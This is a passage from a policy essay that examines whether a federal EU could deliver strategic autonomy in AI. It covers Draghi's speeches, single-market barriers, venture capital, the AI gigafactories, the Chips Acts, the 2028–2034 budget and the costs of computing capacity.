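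This full federation goes well beyond anything European governments are discussing, so it sets an upper limit on what closer integration could achieve. If it could not replace Taiwan's chip factories within ten years, a modest transfer of power to Brussels could not either. Where a full federation would solve a problem, a smaller reform might be enough.

The states would still quarrel under majority voting. Germany's state governments sit in its upper house, the Bundesrat, and can block many federal laws. A similar chamber in a federal EU could delay a chip subsidy that favoured Dresden over Grenoble.

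Two of the powers, export control and investment screening, are important for technology. The EU has a common list of sensitive goods, but national authorities decide on individual exports, so ASML gets its licences from the Dutch government. Through investment screening, governments decide whether a foreign buyer may take over, for example, a European AI company. A regulation that ministers adopted in June 2026 requires every member state to screen investments in AI and other sensitive sectors, but each government alone still decides the outcome, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). The regulation takes full effect on 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

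Federation would change taxation most. Under Article 311 of the TFEU, any new source of EU revenue needs a unanimous vote in the Council and then the approval of every member state.

| Power | Who holds it now | Treaty article and voting rule | What a full federation would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single market rules, including most AI law | EU and states, with the EU in the lead | Arts. 4 and 114 TFEU; qualified majority | Little |
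| Trade and tariffs | EU | Arts. 3 and 207 TFEU; mostly qualified majority | The same government would also control defence and foreign policy |
| Taxes | States | Art. 113 TFEU for indirect taxes, unanimity; Art. 311 TFEU for EU revenue, unanimity and approval by every state | Federal taxes by majority vote |
| Spending and borrowing | Mostly states; the EU within agreed limits | Arts. 311 and 312 TFEU; unanimity for revenue and the long-term budget | A large federal budget and debt backed by federal taxes |
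| Foreign policy and sanctions | States, with a common EU policy where all agree | Arts. 24, 29 and 31 TEU; mostly unanimity | One foreign policy by majority |
| Defence | States | Art. 42 TEU; unanimity | Federal armed forces under one command |
| Export licences | National authorities, under common EU rules | Art. 207 TFEU; qualified majority for the rules, national decisions on licences | One federal licensing authority |
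| Investment screening | National authorities, under common EU rules | Art. 207 TFEU; qualified majority for the rules, national decisions on cases | One federal screening authority |
| Intelligence | States | Art. 4(2) TEU; no EU vote | One federal service |
| Schools, health care and culture | States, with EU support | Art. 6 TFEU; the EU cannot harmonise national laws | Nothing |

### Draghi's three speeches

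Draghi made his case for federation in Oviedo, Leuven and Aachen between October 2025 and May 2026. In Oviedo, Draghi (2025), in *The Pragmatic Federalism Doctrine*, argued that the EU is a confederation that cannot meet the demands it now faces. He said that defence, energy security and frontier technologies need investment on a continental scale, but that responsibility for them remains with states too small to provide it. He conceded that a true federation “would require political conditions that do not exist today”, but said Europe could not wait for them.

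He therefore proposed "pragmatic federalism", in which willing countries go ahead on particular issues and others may join later. For example, countries with strong technology sectors might adopt common rules that help their firms grow, and industrial countries might invest together in semiconductors.

Draghi (2026) was blunter in his Leuven speech, *The Foundations of New Europe*. He argued that other powers respect the EU and negotiate with it as one where it has federated, in trade, competition, the single market and money. On defence, industrial policy and foreign affairs, where it has not, they treat it as a loose group of middle-sized states, each with a veto, and can put pressure on them one at a time. “This model does not produce power,” he said. He added that strength in one area cannot offset weakness in another, because a rival can use Europe's need for military protection to extract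 concessions on trade. According to Chatham House, this happened in the tariff talks of summer 2025, when the Trump administration used Europe's dependence on American protection to weaken Europe's position.

Draghi's contrast between trade and defence is partly persuasive, but unity isn't the only difference between the two. Europe also has a huge market and comparatively weak armed forces. By Draghi's figures, European governments spend €40–70 billion a year on American weapons. A federal army would start with the same equipment. It might gradually buy more in Europe, but federating would not by itself remove this dependence.

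His example of Greenland also partly weakens his case. He credits European governments with discovering their strength when they stood together against American pressure over the island, but they did so as separate states with their vetoes intact. But a threat to European territory may be the easiest case for unity, and governments have found it much harder to agree on protecting a few sanctioned judges.

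In Aachen, Draghi described three weaknesses in Europe's economy: reliance on foreign demand, dependence on foreign suppliers, and a poor position in the technologies of the next decade. Since 1999, trade has grown from 31% to 55% of the euro area's GDP, while it has barely moved in the United States and China. Half the money invested through European funds goes to the United States. He argued that AI makes the delay more dangerous because it improves through use, so the economies that deploy it first could gain a permanent lead.

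Draghi traced all three weaknesses to one cause: Europe opened itself to the world without finishing its own market. This diagnosis does not clearly support federation, because the EU already has more legal authority over its internal market than the US federal government has over America's, and it can pass most market laws by qualified majority. Some of the missing pieces do involve taxes, where any member state has a veto. But Draghi also blames vested interests that profit from an unfinished market, and they would lobby a federal government too.

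To deal with the politics, he proposed that willing countries go ahead, each with the approval of its voters. He argued that action by all 27 members often falls so far short that it does more harm than good, because committees dilute what leaders agree. He did not promise self-sufficiency, which he thinks would cost too much.

Draghi's favourite precedent is the euro. A group of willing countries gave up their currencies and built a central bank with real authority, and others joined later. Chatham House compares his plan to the Schengen agreement on open borders, which five countries began outside the EU's legal framework in 1985. It doubts that national leaders will follow either model, since they prefer looser arrangements in strategic areas. Draghi's eventual goal is a federation, but he has set no date for it.

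### Five premises

The claim that Europe must federate to gain strategic autonomy rests on five premises. Draghi doesn't present his case as a formal argument, and he would probably soften some of its steps. If the first three premises are true, a federation would make Europe more autonomous. That is a good reason to form one only if the other two are also true.

1. Dependence gives other states harmful power over Europe. The suspension of Fable 5 and the sanctions on International Criminal Court staff both support this. It would be wrong for any service that Europe could quickly replace or protect by threatening to retaliate.

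2. Political division is a main cause of Europe's weakness. If rich countries with a single government, such as Japan, depend just as heavily on American cloud services and models, then market size, a late start or a shortage of risk capital may explain more. It would also count against this premise if European firms had fallen furthest behind in areas where the EU already acts as one. China's difficulties with AI chips show that unity is not enough, but they don't show that division is harmless.

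3. A federation would supply what Europe lacks. It could have a single export licensing authority within months, because that takes only a law and some officials. Factories and experienced engineers take much longer. Evidence against this premise would include large states that spent heavily on a missing technology for many years and still failed to master it, or federal parliaments that scattered such money among their members' home regions.

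4. Nothing less than a federation would do. A single working alternative would refute this in its own policy area. A dozen governments might buy computing capacity together, or all 27 might agree to majority voting on sanctions under the present treaties. Draghi's strategy creates a difficulty here, since the better his coalitions work, the less Europe needs the federation he hopes they will lead to. He could reply that the euro succeeded only because its members created a federal kind of institution to run it.

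5. Europe could form a federation in time and at an acceptable cost. Draghi cites a Eurobarometer survey in which nine in ten citizens want the EU to act with greater unity and three quarters want it to have more resources. Many of them might answer differently if a pollster asked about giving up their country's veto or army. Rejection by governments or voters would defeat this premise, and so would a transition that outlasted the years in which countries are settling their positions in AI. The costs also include the risk of larger mistakes, because a bad technology policy that now harms one country could become binding on all 27.

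## One market and one pool of private capital

Technology firms are a good test of whether political division is a main cause of Europe's weakness. If it is, European firms stay small because they have to sell in 27 national markets and raise money in 27 financial systems. Adilbish, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Europe’s Productivity Weakness* that small markets and a shortage of finance from investors, as opposed to banks, are key bottlenecks for Europe's leading firms.

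But American cloud companies sell in the same 27 markets and dominate them, so national differences evidently don't stop a company that is already large. They do more harm to a European start-up, which has to deal with them when it has ten employees and no legal department, while its American rival has usually grown large at home first.

### From one country to five

Take a start-up in Lisbon that makes AI software for scheduling appointments at private clinics and wants to expand to Spain, France, Belgium and Germany. EU law lets it sell there from Lisbon, but most of its difficulties begin when it opens offices, hires people and looks for foreign investors.

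Each subsidiary follows the company law of its own country, and a Berlin investor considering buying shares in the parent company needs advice on Portuguese law. If the business fails, the parent and its German subsidiary will usually go through separate insolvency proceedings, with different rules about which creditors are paid first.

Start-ups often can't match the salaries at large companies, so they give employees options to buy shares later at a fixed price. Belgium usually taxes these options soon after employees receive them, before anyone knows whether they will be worth anything. France has a scheme for young companies that taxes employees only when they sell their shares. A start-up with employees in both countries therefore needs a different plan for each.

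A company must also file corporate tax returns wherever it has an office, and sometimes where it has only a salesperson who signs contracts. VAT rules differ by country too, and Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues (2025) count 27 national frameworks in *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?*, an article for the European Central Bank. Employment law mostly follows the place of work, so a company with even one engineer in Munich must follow German rules on dismissal.

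The EU does have a single data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but national and regional authorities enforce it. Garicano (2025), in *The Myth of the Single Market*, describes how the Austrian, French and Italian authorities ruled separately in 2022 that websites using Google Analytics had broken the GDPR, while the tool remained legal elsewhere. The example is weaker than he suggests, since all three authorities reached the same conclusion. Still, their rulings were spread over five months, and a company active in several countries had to follow each case.

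Language would remain a barrier under any constitution. Clinics want software, contracts and technical support in their own language, and federations such as Belgium and Switzerland still have several languages. AI translation has made this barrier cheaper to overcome, but it helps less with differences in how doctors work and how health systems pay them.

The EU could remove some of the other barriers under its present treaties, though the voting rule differs from one to the next.

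| Barrier | Where it comes from | How the EU could change it now |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | National law | Qualified majority for common rules; unanimity for a company form separate from national law |
| Insolvency | National law | Qualified majority |
| Employee shares | Mostly national tax law | Unanimity |
| Corporate tax and VAT | National law, within EU limits on VAT | Unanimity |
| Employment | National law on top of EU minimum standards | Qualified majority for some standards; unanimity for dismissal and social security |
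| Data protection | One EU law that separate authorities apply | Qualified majority |
| Language, habits and taste | Neither national nor EU law | No vote would remove it |

### The 44% and 110% estimates

The best-known measure of these barriers comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which estimated in 2024 that trade costs within Europe were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on manufactured goods and 110% on services. The figure for goods traded between US states was 15%, according to the IMF text quoted in Conversable Economist's *Europe’s Internal Trade Barriers* (2025). Draghi made the European figures famous in a February 2025 newspaper article.

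Economists infer these tariffs, which nobody actually charges, from how much countries trade. They use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two places from the size of their economies and the distance between them, usually with adjustments for factors such as a shared language. They then compare trade across borders with trade inside each country. European countries trade far less with each other than the model would predict if borders made no difference, so economists calculate the tariff that would reduce trade by that much.

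Head and Mayer (2021), in *The United States of Europe*, make the conversion with a short formula:

tariff equivalent = exp(−β/ε) − 1

Here β measures how much a border reduces trade, and ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly buyers react to higher costs. In one of their estimates for 1997, β is −1.94, so countries bought about a seventh as much from each other as they would have without the border. That reduction is equivalent to a tariff of 47% if the elasticity is 5, but 91% if it is 3, so published estimates vary a great deal.

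| Estimate | Goods within the EU | Goods between US states | Services within the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | 44% (manufacturing) | 15% | 110% |
| IMF, November 2025 | About 40% | About 26% | No estimate |
| Head and Mayer, for 2017 | 13% for the 15 older members, 8% for all 28 | 10% | No estimate |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | 67% (54% for manufacturing) | No estimate | 95% |

The method counts anything that reduces trade across borders as a trade barrier, unless the model adjusts for it. Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a former member of the European Central Bank's executive board, gives the example of wine. Italians mostly drink Italian wine and the French mostly drink French wine, and the method counts this as a barrier although no law causes it. In *Europe's Internal Tariffs*, Bini Smaghi (2025) also objects that the 44% figure averages older members with newer ones such as Romania and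 Croatia, whose firms have had less time to build up trade. The IMF calls its own figures an upper bound.

Most of the models adjust for distance and language, so critics are less persuasive when they say that the estimates count both as barriers. But the adjustments are crude and miss personal ties. When Head and Mayer later added data on Facebook friendships to their model, the estimated effect of borders fell significantly, according to Bernasconi and colleagues. Some of the supposed tariff may reflect the fact that a buyer in Lyon, for example, knows more people in Paris than in Turin.

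The American figures are the most useful for judging federation, because they show how much of this cost remains in a country with one federal government and one main language. The IMF's *Making European Reforms a Success on the Ground* (November 2025) put EU countries and US states into the same model for the first time, and reported trade costs of about 40% between EU members and 26% between states. A federation as integrated as the United States would therefore remove about 14 percentage points of the 40. No one can make this comparison for services, because the United States lacks the necessary data on trade between states. The 110% figure also leaves out sales through local subsidiaries, which many service companies use to enter foreign markets.

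Bernasconi and colleagues compare the rest of the EU with the Netherlands, the member state with the lowest estimated trade costs. If the others matched it, costs would fall by about 8 percentage points for goods, raising welfare by 1.3%, and by about 9 points for services, raising welfare by 1.8%. The Netherlands reached this level under the current treaties, though its ports and location helped.

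Europe is much further behind in the movement of people. Head and Mayer's method puts the barriers to migration within the EU at the equivalent of a tax of around 2,000%, compared with 256% between US states. The IMF's *Reforming under pressure* (2026) estimates that the barriers to moving between European countries are about eight times as high as those to a comparable move within the United States. These extreme figures include homesickness and language as well as pension rights that workers can't take with them. The barriers matter to AI companies because they compete for a small number of experienced engineers.

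According to the IMF's simulation, the EU would raise its productivity by about 20% if it cut its internal barriers to American levels and its members also reformed their own economies to match the world's best. About half of this gain comes from the domestic reforms, such as labour rules that make it easier for workers to change jobs. National governments could make these reforms without EU action, and forming a federation would not automatically bring them about if it left such rules to its members.

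### Where the money comes from

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet, as Mistral does, meets fewer national barriers than one that sells software to clinics. But it needs far more money, and before it has many customers. Start-ups usually get this money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail.

European companies are less than a third as likely as American ones to receive venture capital, according to the IMF's data, and those that get it raise about half as much. European start-ups also rely more on local investors. In the EU, 60% of a start-up's investors come from its own country and fewer than 20% from other EU countries. In the United States, about 30% come from the start-up's own state and 50% from other states.

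The shortage is worst in later rounds, when a company needs hundreds of millions to expand. The European Investment Bank found in 2024 that European scale-ups had raised about half as much by their tenth year as comparable companies in San Francisco, and that a foreign investor led more than four-fifths of their deals. Lovable, the Swedish AI company, raised $330 million in December 2025 in a round led by two American funds, one of them owned by Google's parent company. Mistral is a partial exception because ASML led its €1.7 billion round in September 2025 and contributed €1.3 billion, though Nvidia and several American venture funds also took part.

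Foreign investors are usually good for the company, since they bring experience and contacts as well as money. But Europe loses out if the company later moves its headquarters abroad or lists its shares in New York. The IMF's *Europe's Integration Imperative* (2025) put the value of the EU's stock exchanges at 60% of GDP in 2024, compared with more than 200% for the two largest American exchanges. A founder who wants to sell shares to the public will find more buyers in New York.

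Europe has plenty of savings. Its households hold about €10 trillion in bank deposits, but banks rarely lend to start-ups because these have no profits and little to pledge as security. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, estimated in a 2024 report for EU leaders that some €300 billion of European savings goes abroad every year, mainly to the United States. Some of it returns as American venture capital.

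The EU's largest shortfall in private capital is in pension funds. Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness put the EU's pension assets at 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden held 62% of those EU assets. Germany, France and Italy pay most pensions directly from the contributions of current workers, which leaves little to invest.

Harmonising laws would narrow the venture capital gap only slightly. The IMF estimates that a common legal regime for companies would increase venture capital flows between EU countries by 13%, and that abolishing withholding taxes on dividends would increase them by 20%. Together the two changes would produce about 6% more deals a year. Even that increase assumes that funds have as much money as start-ups can use. A well-designed European company form might attract more investors than the IMF's historical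 data suggest, but the effect would have to be many times larger to close a threefold gap.

### EU Inc. and the Savings and Investments Union

The EU has tried before to give companies a single legal form, introducing the European Company, or SE, in 2004. *The Constitution of Innovation* (Garicano, Holmström and Petit, 2025) reports that only 3,000 to 5,000 of the EU's 23 million companies have adopted it, and most of those that have are large. Founders faced costly procedures, including negotiations over employee participation. The SE's rules also referred to national law so often that companies still needed lawyers in each country.

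In March 2026 the Commission proposed a successor called EU Inc. Founders would be able to register one online within 48 hours in any member state, under the same core rules. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It had also considered a directive, which each country would have turned into its own national rules, producing 27 versions. EU Inc. would leave employment law and most tax to the member states, so the start-up from Lisbon would still need a German payroll and a Belgian tax adviser. By the end of 2026 founders could not yet register an EU Inc.

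The Commission wants governments to adopt EU Inc. by qualified majority. That could cause legal trouble, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that a European cooperative, a new legal form alongside the national ones, required unanimity. Making EU Inc. more independent of national law would make it more useful to investors but would also strengthen the case for requiring unanimity. The United States avoids this problem without a federal company law, because its start-ups choose which state to incorporate in, usually Delaware, whose rules investors everywhere know.

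The EU's plan for private capital is the Savings and Investments Union, which the Commission launched in March 2025 to move household savings from deposits into investments. The Commission has since proposed wider use of workplace and personal pensions, and it wants the European Securities and Markets Authority to supervise the most important exchanges and clearing houses directly. Luxembourg and Ireland, which have large fund industries, have resisted central supervision. At the end of 2026, national authorities still supervised most of Europe's capital markets.

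EU institutions have also set out a "One Europe, One Market" roadmap for removing the remaining barriers. Earlier plans with the same aim achieved little. *Beyond Fragmentation* (2026), from the Greek policy institute ELIAMEP, cites the European Court of Auditors' finding that about 60% of the barriers to services identified more than two decades ago still exist.

### Reform within today's treaties

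Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, wrote *The Constitution of Innovation* with the Nobel laureate Bengt Holmström and the lawyer Nicolas Petit in November 2025. They want the EU to concentrate on prosperity and making its market work, and they think it can do so without a new treaty or new powers. If they are right, the EU could complete the market that Draghi describes as unfinished by enforcing its existing rules, without becoming a federation.

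In 1979, the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur for containing too little alcohol. The ruling established that a product legal in one member state should be legal in all, unless a government has a good public reason to block it. In practice, governments find many such reasons, and a company that disagrees has to complain to the Commission or go to court. In 2004, Denmark blocked Kellogg's fortified cereals on health grounds, although they were on sale in the rest of the EU. Most start-ups, unlike Kellogg's, could not afford years of dispute and would give up.

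The Commission has meanwhile become less active in enforcing market rules. It opened 173 new single market cases in 2024, about a quarter of the number a decade earlier, according to Garicano. The average case lasted almost four years, and governments that lost in court took another five to comply. He thinks the Commission avoids confronting governments because it needs their support for its plans in other areas, such as defence and housing.

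Garicano and colleagues would let companies take such cases to new specialised courts. These would rule within 180 days, award damages and bind every member state. The treaties already allow specialised courts attached to the EU's General Court. Garicano and colleagues would also have the EU replace directives with regulations wherever the treaties permit. Wherever the EU had passed a market law, national and local rules on the same subject would cease to apply, which they call "federal field preemption" after an American doctrine. Their other proposals include expiry dates for EU laws and a company regime that, unlike the SE, does not depend on national law.

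The courts are the most promising of these ideas, because companies could use them even when the Commission prefers not to act. Uniform regulations would help less than Garicano and his co-authors expect, because the GDPR is itself a regulation and, as Garicano's example shows, several authorities still enforce it separately. The EU would also need common enforcement. They propose this against governments that break market rules, but not for companies that face several regulators.

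Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, calls the manifesto "largely anecdotal" in *About ‘The Constitution of Innovation’* (2025). He notes that it offers no evidence that the EU's many other goals caused the fragmentation of its market. He questions its claim that the GDPR reduced European technology venture investment by 26% relative to the United States. The underlying studies use data up to April 2019, less than a year after the law took effect, so they can't show whether the reduction lasted. He also objects to making prosperity the dominant aim, because EU law also requires the protection of fundamental rights.

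Mantelero's criticism weakens the manifesto's argument against regulation, which is the part least relevant to federation. The argument for better enforcement is based on the Commission's own case numbers, which he doesn't dispute. IMF economists also favour practical steps, including an optional company regime. *Lifting Binding Constraints on Growth in Europe* (Arnold, Dizioli and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an initial set of such measures would raise the EU's GDP by around 3% over ten years.

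Politics is a greater obstacle than treaty law. Bini Smaghi (2025), in *Who’s to Blame for the EU’s “Internal Tariffs”?*, observes that the governments complaining about internal barriers are the ones that enforce them. The same governments would have to vote in the Council for the new courts. A federal parliament might approve them more easily, since its members would not also run national ministries, although the chamber of states could still defend local interests.

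### Federal tax, insolvency, supervision and pensions

A federation would make the clearest difference to tax. The Commission first proposed a common base for corporate tax in 2011, but governments have never agreed on one. In December 2024 they agreed to speed up refunds of withholding tax to foreign investors, but mainly for listed shares and only from 2030. A federal parliament could pass such laws by majority. Companies would still deal with more than one tax system, because the member states would keep their own taxes, as American states do.

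The EU could also have a single insolvency code and a single supervisor for its capital markets. The United States has a federal bankruptcy code. Garicano and colleagues report that when the country let companies bypass state securities laws, late-stage firms became four times more likely to attract investors from other states. The EU can already legislate in both areas by qualified majority, and in November 2025 the Council and the Parliament agreed to harmonise parts of insolvency law. A federation would probably go further and faster, mainly because national governments would no longer be protecting their own supervisors and courts.

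Pension funds would take longest to build up. A federal law requiring employers and workers to pay 2% of wages into investment funds would raise roughly €170 billion a year. After ten years the funds would hold around €1.7 trillion before returns, less than a tenth of the EU's annual output, and only a small part would go into venture capital. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden built up their pension funds without a federal EU, and other member states could start now.

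Even if Europe had larger funds and one supervisor, savers could still invest in the United States, and many would. They buy American shares largely because these have earned more in recent years. Making investment across Europe cheaper and simpler would help good European companies compete for that money, but it could also make it easier for savers to buy shares in American companies such as Nvidia.

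## Public money and computing capacity

Governments can pay for data centres and chip factories that private investors won't finance, but the EU has little money of its own for this. Its 2026 budget is €192.8 billion, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. That is 1% of its members' combined national income, and the largest shares go to farmers and poorer regions.

### How the EU pays for technology

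Every seven years the EU sets limits on its spending in a multiannual financial framework, which needs every member government's approval. The current one ends in 2027. Most public money for technology comes from national budgets, often as subsidies to companies, known as state aid. The Commission checks that large subsidies don't distort competition too much, but it can't tell governments what to support. Rich countries can therefore spend far more than poor ones. Germany promised €5 billion, about an eighth of Latvia's annual output, for a chip factory that TSMC is building in Dresden with three European partners.

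The EU and national governments pool money for some projects through joint undertakings, such as EuroHPC for supercomputers. EuroHPC oversees 19 AI factories, which help start-ups and researchers use its computers. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). European governments can evidently build a first-rate scientific machine together without a federation. But JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, while the largest American AI data centres have hundreds of thousands.

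The EU also borrows occasionally. After the pandemic it raised several hundred billion euros for grants and loans to its members, and in 2028 it must start repaying the money it borrowed for the grants. All 27 members had to approve the borrowing, and a single government can hold up such plans. In early 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), Hungary refused to approve a budget change needed for a loan to Ukraine until Russian oil flowed again through the Druzhba pipeline.

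### Committed and "mobilised" money

EU announcements usually give the sum that the EU hopes a programme will "mobilise", which includes money that national governments and private investors might add. Committed money, which the EU or a government has promised to spend, can be far less. In 2014, for example, the Commission announced a €315 billion investment plan backed by €21 billion in guarantees and public funds. The larger figure also overstates what such a programme adds, because companies would have made some of those investments anyway.

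### The AI gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, with €20 billion for up to five sites, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*. The call for bids opened 17 months later, on 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites, but the public contribution had halved to €10 billion, as Sedlák points out in *Sliby vs. realita*. The Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion.

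Four of the seven AI gigafactories would have at least 75,000 advanced processors each and the other three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

The EU and national governments will promise to buy computing time from AI gigafactories once they are running, but won't pay for construction, so the companies that build them must raise the money first. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's promise can cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. A guaranteed customer makes it easier for the companies to borrow, but they still have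 to find other customers for most of the capacity.

The EU could contribute up to €500 million to each smaller site and up to €1 billion to each larger one, or €5 billion in all. Only €1 billion of this comes from the current budget, and the other €4 billion depends on the next budget, which governments have not agreed. The EU has therefore firmly committed about a thirtieth of the €30 billion headline figure, and member states have to match that €1 billion.

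The processors for the EU's AI gigafactories will be mostly American. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply them, and the Commission presents the letters as part of the recent trade agreement with the United States. Such letters would not stop Washington from restricting exports.

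Many of the customers could be American too. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies rent capacity and resell it on terms that need not meet the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable are the ones Europe wants to depend on less. Their rent could still help finance a site that Europe would control in an emergency. But capacity rented to Amazon would be of little use to European developers during a cut-off unless a government could requisition it.

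By the end of November 2026 the EU had not chosen any sites for its AI gigafactories. In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Groups may still have been interested, since 76 had come forward in an informal round in 2025 and bidders often wait until the last few days.

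The Commission then set separate deadlines for the two parts of the tender. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the first to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and promise their share. The second is now 30 December, to give bidders more time. A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company preparing a bid, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

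The February deadline is good evidence for the federalists. Eighteen member states are buying computing time alongside EuroHPC, and each has to find the money in its own budget. A federal government would need only one budget, which might save several months, but not years. Federations also have budget disputes. The US government, for example, shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025 because Congress could not agree on spending.

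The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites to open within 18 months. That would be quicker than the 24 months an American data centre normally takes, and less than half the German average.

### The two Chips Acts

The Commission proposed the first Chips Act in February 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage. It announced at least €43 billion in investment and expected private investors to add a similar amount. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (European Court of Auditors, 2025) found that the Commission was responsible for only about 10% of the public funding. National governments provided most of the rest, and the Commission had neither a mandate to coordinate their spending nor full information about it.

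The Act was meant to help raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. That share was 9.8% in 2022, according to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025), and the Commission forecasts 11.7% for 2030. A 2013 strategy had already missed a similar goal. European chipmaking capacity grew by 63% in the decade to 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster. The auditors criticised the Commission for rushing out the Act without fully analysing why the earlier strategy had failed. The Commission replied that it had already committed 85% of its chips budget, according to Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors*. That reply addresses the pace of spending, but the auditors' main concern was that the budget was too small for the target.

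The auditors also warned that a few very large projects receive most of the money, so one cancellation can do a lot of damage. Intel cancelled its planned factories in Magdeburg in July 2025, although Germany had offered it about €10 billion. Intel was short of money and customers, and a federal subsidy would not have changed that.

A federation could coordinate chip subsidies, which the Commission cannot do now. But even a 20% share of the chip market would not make Europe autonomous in AI, because it could double its output of chips for cars and industrial machines and still need Nvidia's processors.

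In June 2026 the Commission proposed a successor, the Chips Act 2.0, in a technology package that also contains the Cloud and AI Development Act, which includes rules on sovereign cloud services. The largest financial goal listed in Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) is €200 billion for data centres by 2036. The Commission also wants €120 billion for chips and €100 billion for gigafactories, AI and cloud services. These are mostly targets for mobilising investment. The Commission acknowledges that public budgets can't cover them and wants to use public money to attract private investors. The EU's own contribution would come mainly from a new European Competitiveness Fund in the next long-term budget.

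### The 2028–2034 budget

The Commission proposed the next long-term budget in July 2025, and governments have been cutting it since. In October 2026 Ireland, which chaired the Council's negotiations, suggested reducing it by 8% to €1.6 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *EU presidency proposes 8% cut to 2028-2034 EU budget to €1.6tn* (2026). In November António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a cut of about 10%. He also suggested repaying the EU's debt more slowly and introducing a 3% levy on digital services, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). Every member state would have to approve the levy.

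The Competitiveness Fund would combine 14 existing programmes. The Commission proposed €234.3 billion for it, and the European Parliament's industry committee wants €264.35 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). Governments are moving towards a smaller fund. In late November, Parliament president Roberta Metsola complained that Costa's latest plan would leave the fund €52.5 billion below the Commission's proposal, as The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament leader warns bloc risking cohesion with deep budget cuts* (2026) reports. Still, the plan would more than double spending on competitiveness compared with the current budget.

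EU leaders failed to agree on 26 November and were still far from a deal, according to The Irish Times' *EU leaders 'light years away' from landing deal* (2026). They planned to try again in mid-December. The European Council had said in June that a deal before the end of 2026 would leave enough time to pass the laws needed for money to reach recipients without interruption in January 2028. A later deal could also delay the second phase of the gigafactories.

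### What a federal levy would buy

If a federation raised an extra 0.5% of the EU's output every year and spent it all on AI data centres, it would spend about €96 billion a year on them, about half the EU's whole 2026 budget. This estimate uses the combined national income implied by that budget, about €19.3 trillion, which is close to total output.

The cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre is less certain. The gigafactory plan implies €30 billion for at least 600,000 processors, or €50,000 each including the building. If each processor needs two kilowatts, counting cooling and networking, a gigawatt would power 500,000 of them and cost €25 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave investors an estimate of $50–60 billion in August 2025, or €44–52 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. He has an interest in large figures, but the Commission states its costs as minimums. At a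 middle value of €40 billion, each year of the levy would pay for 2.4 gigawatts.

That would be a huge increase for Europe, which should have about two gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2026, but it would still be small by American standards. Early in 2026, company forecasts and analysts' estimates put that year's capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at around $650 billion, or €566 billion. The levy would raise about a sixth of this, though some of the companies' spending is on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. A federation would need a levy of about 3% of output to match the four companies with public money. The Commission's target of €200 billion for data centres by 2036 is about €20 billion a year, or roughly two weeks of the four companies' forecast spending.

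The calculation assumes that the levy doesn't replace investment that governments or companies would have made anyway. In the table, one other assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Gigawatts from one year's levy |
|---|---|
| Central case, €40 billion per gigawatt | 2.4 |
| Cost implied by the gigafactory plan, €25 billion | 3.9 |
| Huang's upper estimate, €52 billion | 1.8 |
| The levy also pays for five years of electricity at 2025 wholesale prices | 2.2 |
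| The same, at twice the electricity price | 2.0 |
| The levy also pays €3 billion per gigawatt for power plants and grid lines | 2.2 |
| Processors cost 50% more because supply is short | 1.8 |
| The United States blocks exports of processors | Almost none |

The row on processor prices is based on processors making up 65% of the cost, in line with Huang's estimate of Nvidia's share. On that assumption, about €63 billion of the levy would go to Nvidia or its competitors every year. Installed processors would keep running if supplies were cut off, but Europe would still need American suppliers to replace them or add more.

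After five years the levy would have paid for about 12 gigawatts of computing capacity. If all of it were running by 2031, in addition to the capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts, Europe's share of the world total would rise from a little over 5% to about 9%. A much larger share would also require more private investment.

### Electricity and grid connections

Supplying enough electricity is a bigger problem than its price, which hardly changes the result. Twelve gigawatts of data centres running constantly at full power would use about 105 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 4% of the EU's consumption and nearly as much as the Netherlands uses. They need power day and night, so wind and solar farms would need support from batteries, nuclear plants or gas.

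Local grids may reach their limits long before Europe runs short of electricity. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator refused to connect most new ones around Dublin. American developers sometimes avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines beside the data centre. Europeans could do the same, but gas costs them several times as much as it costs Americans.

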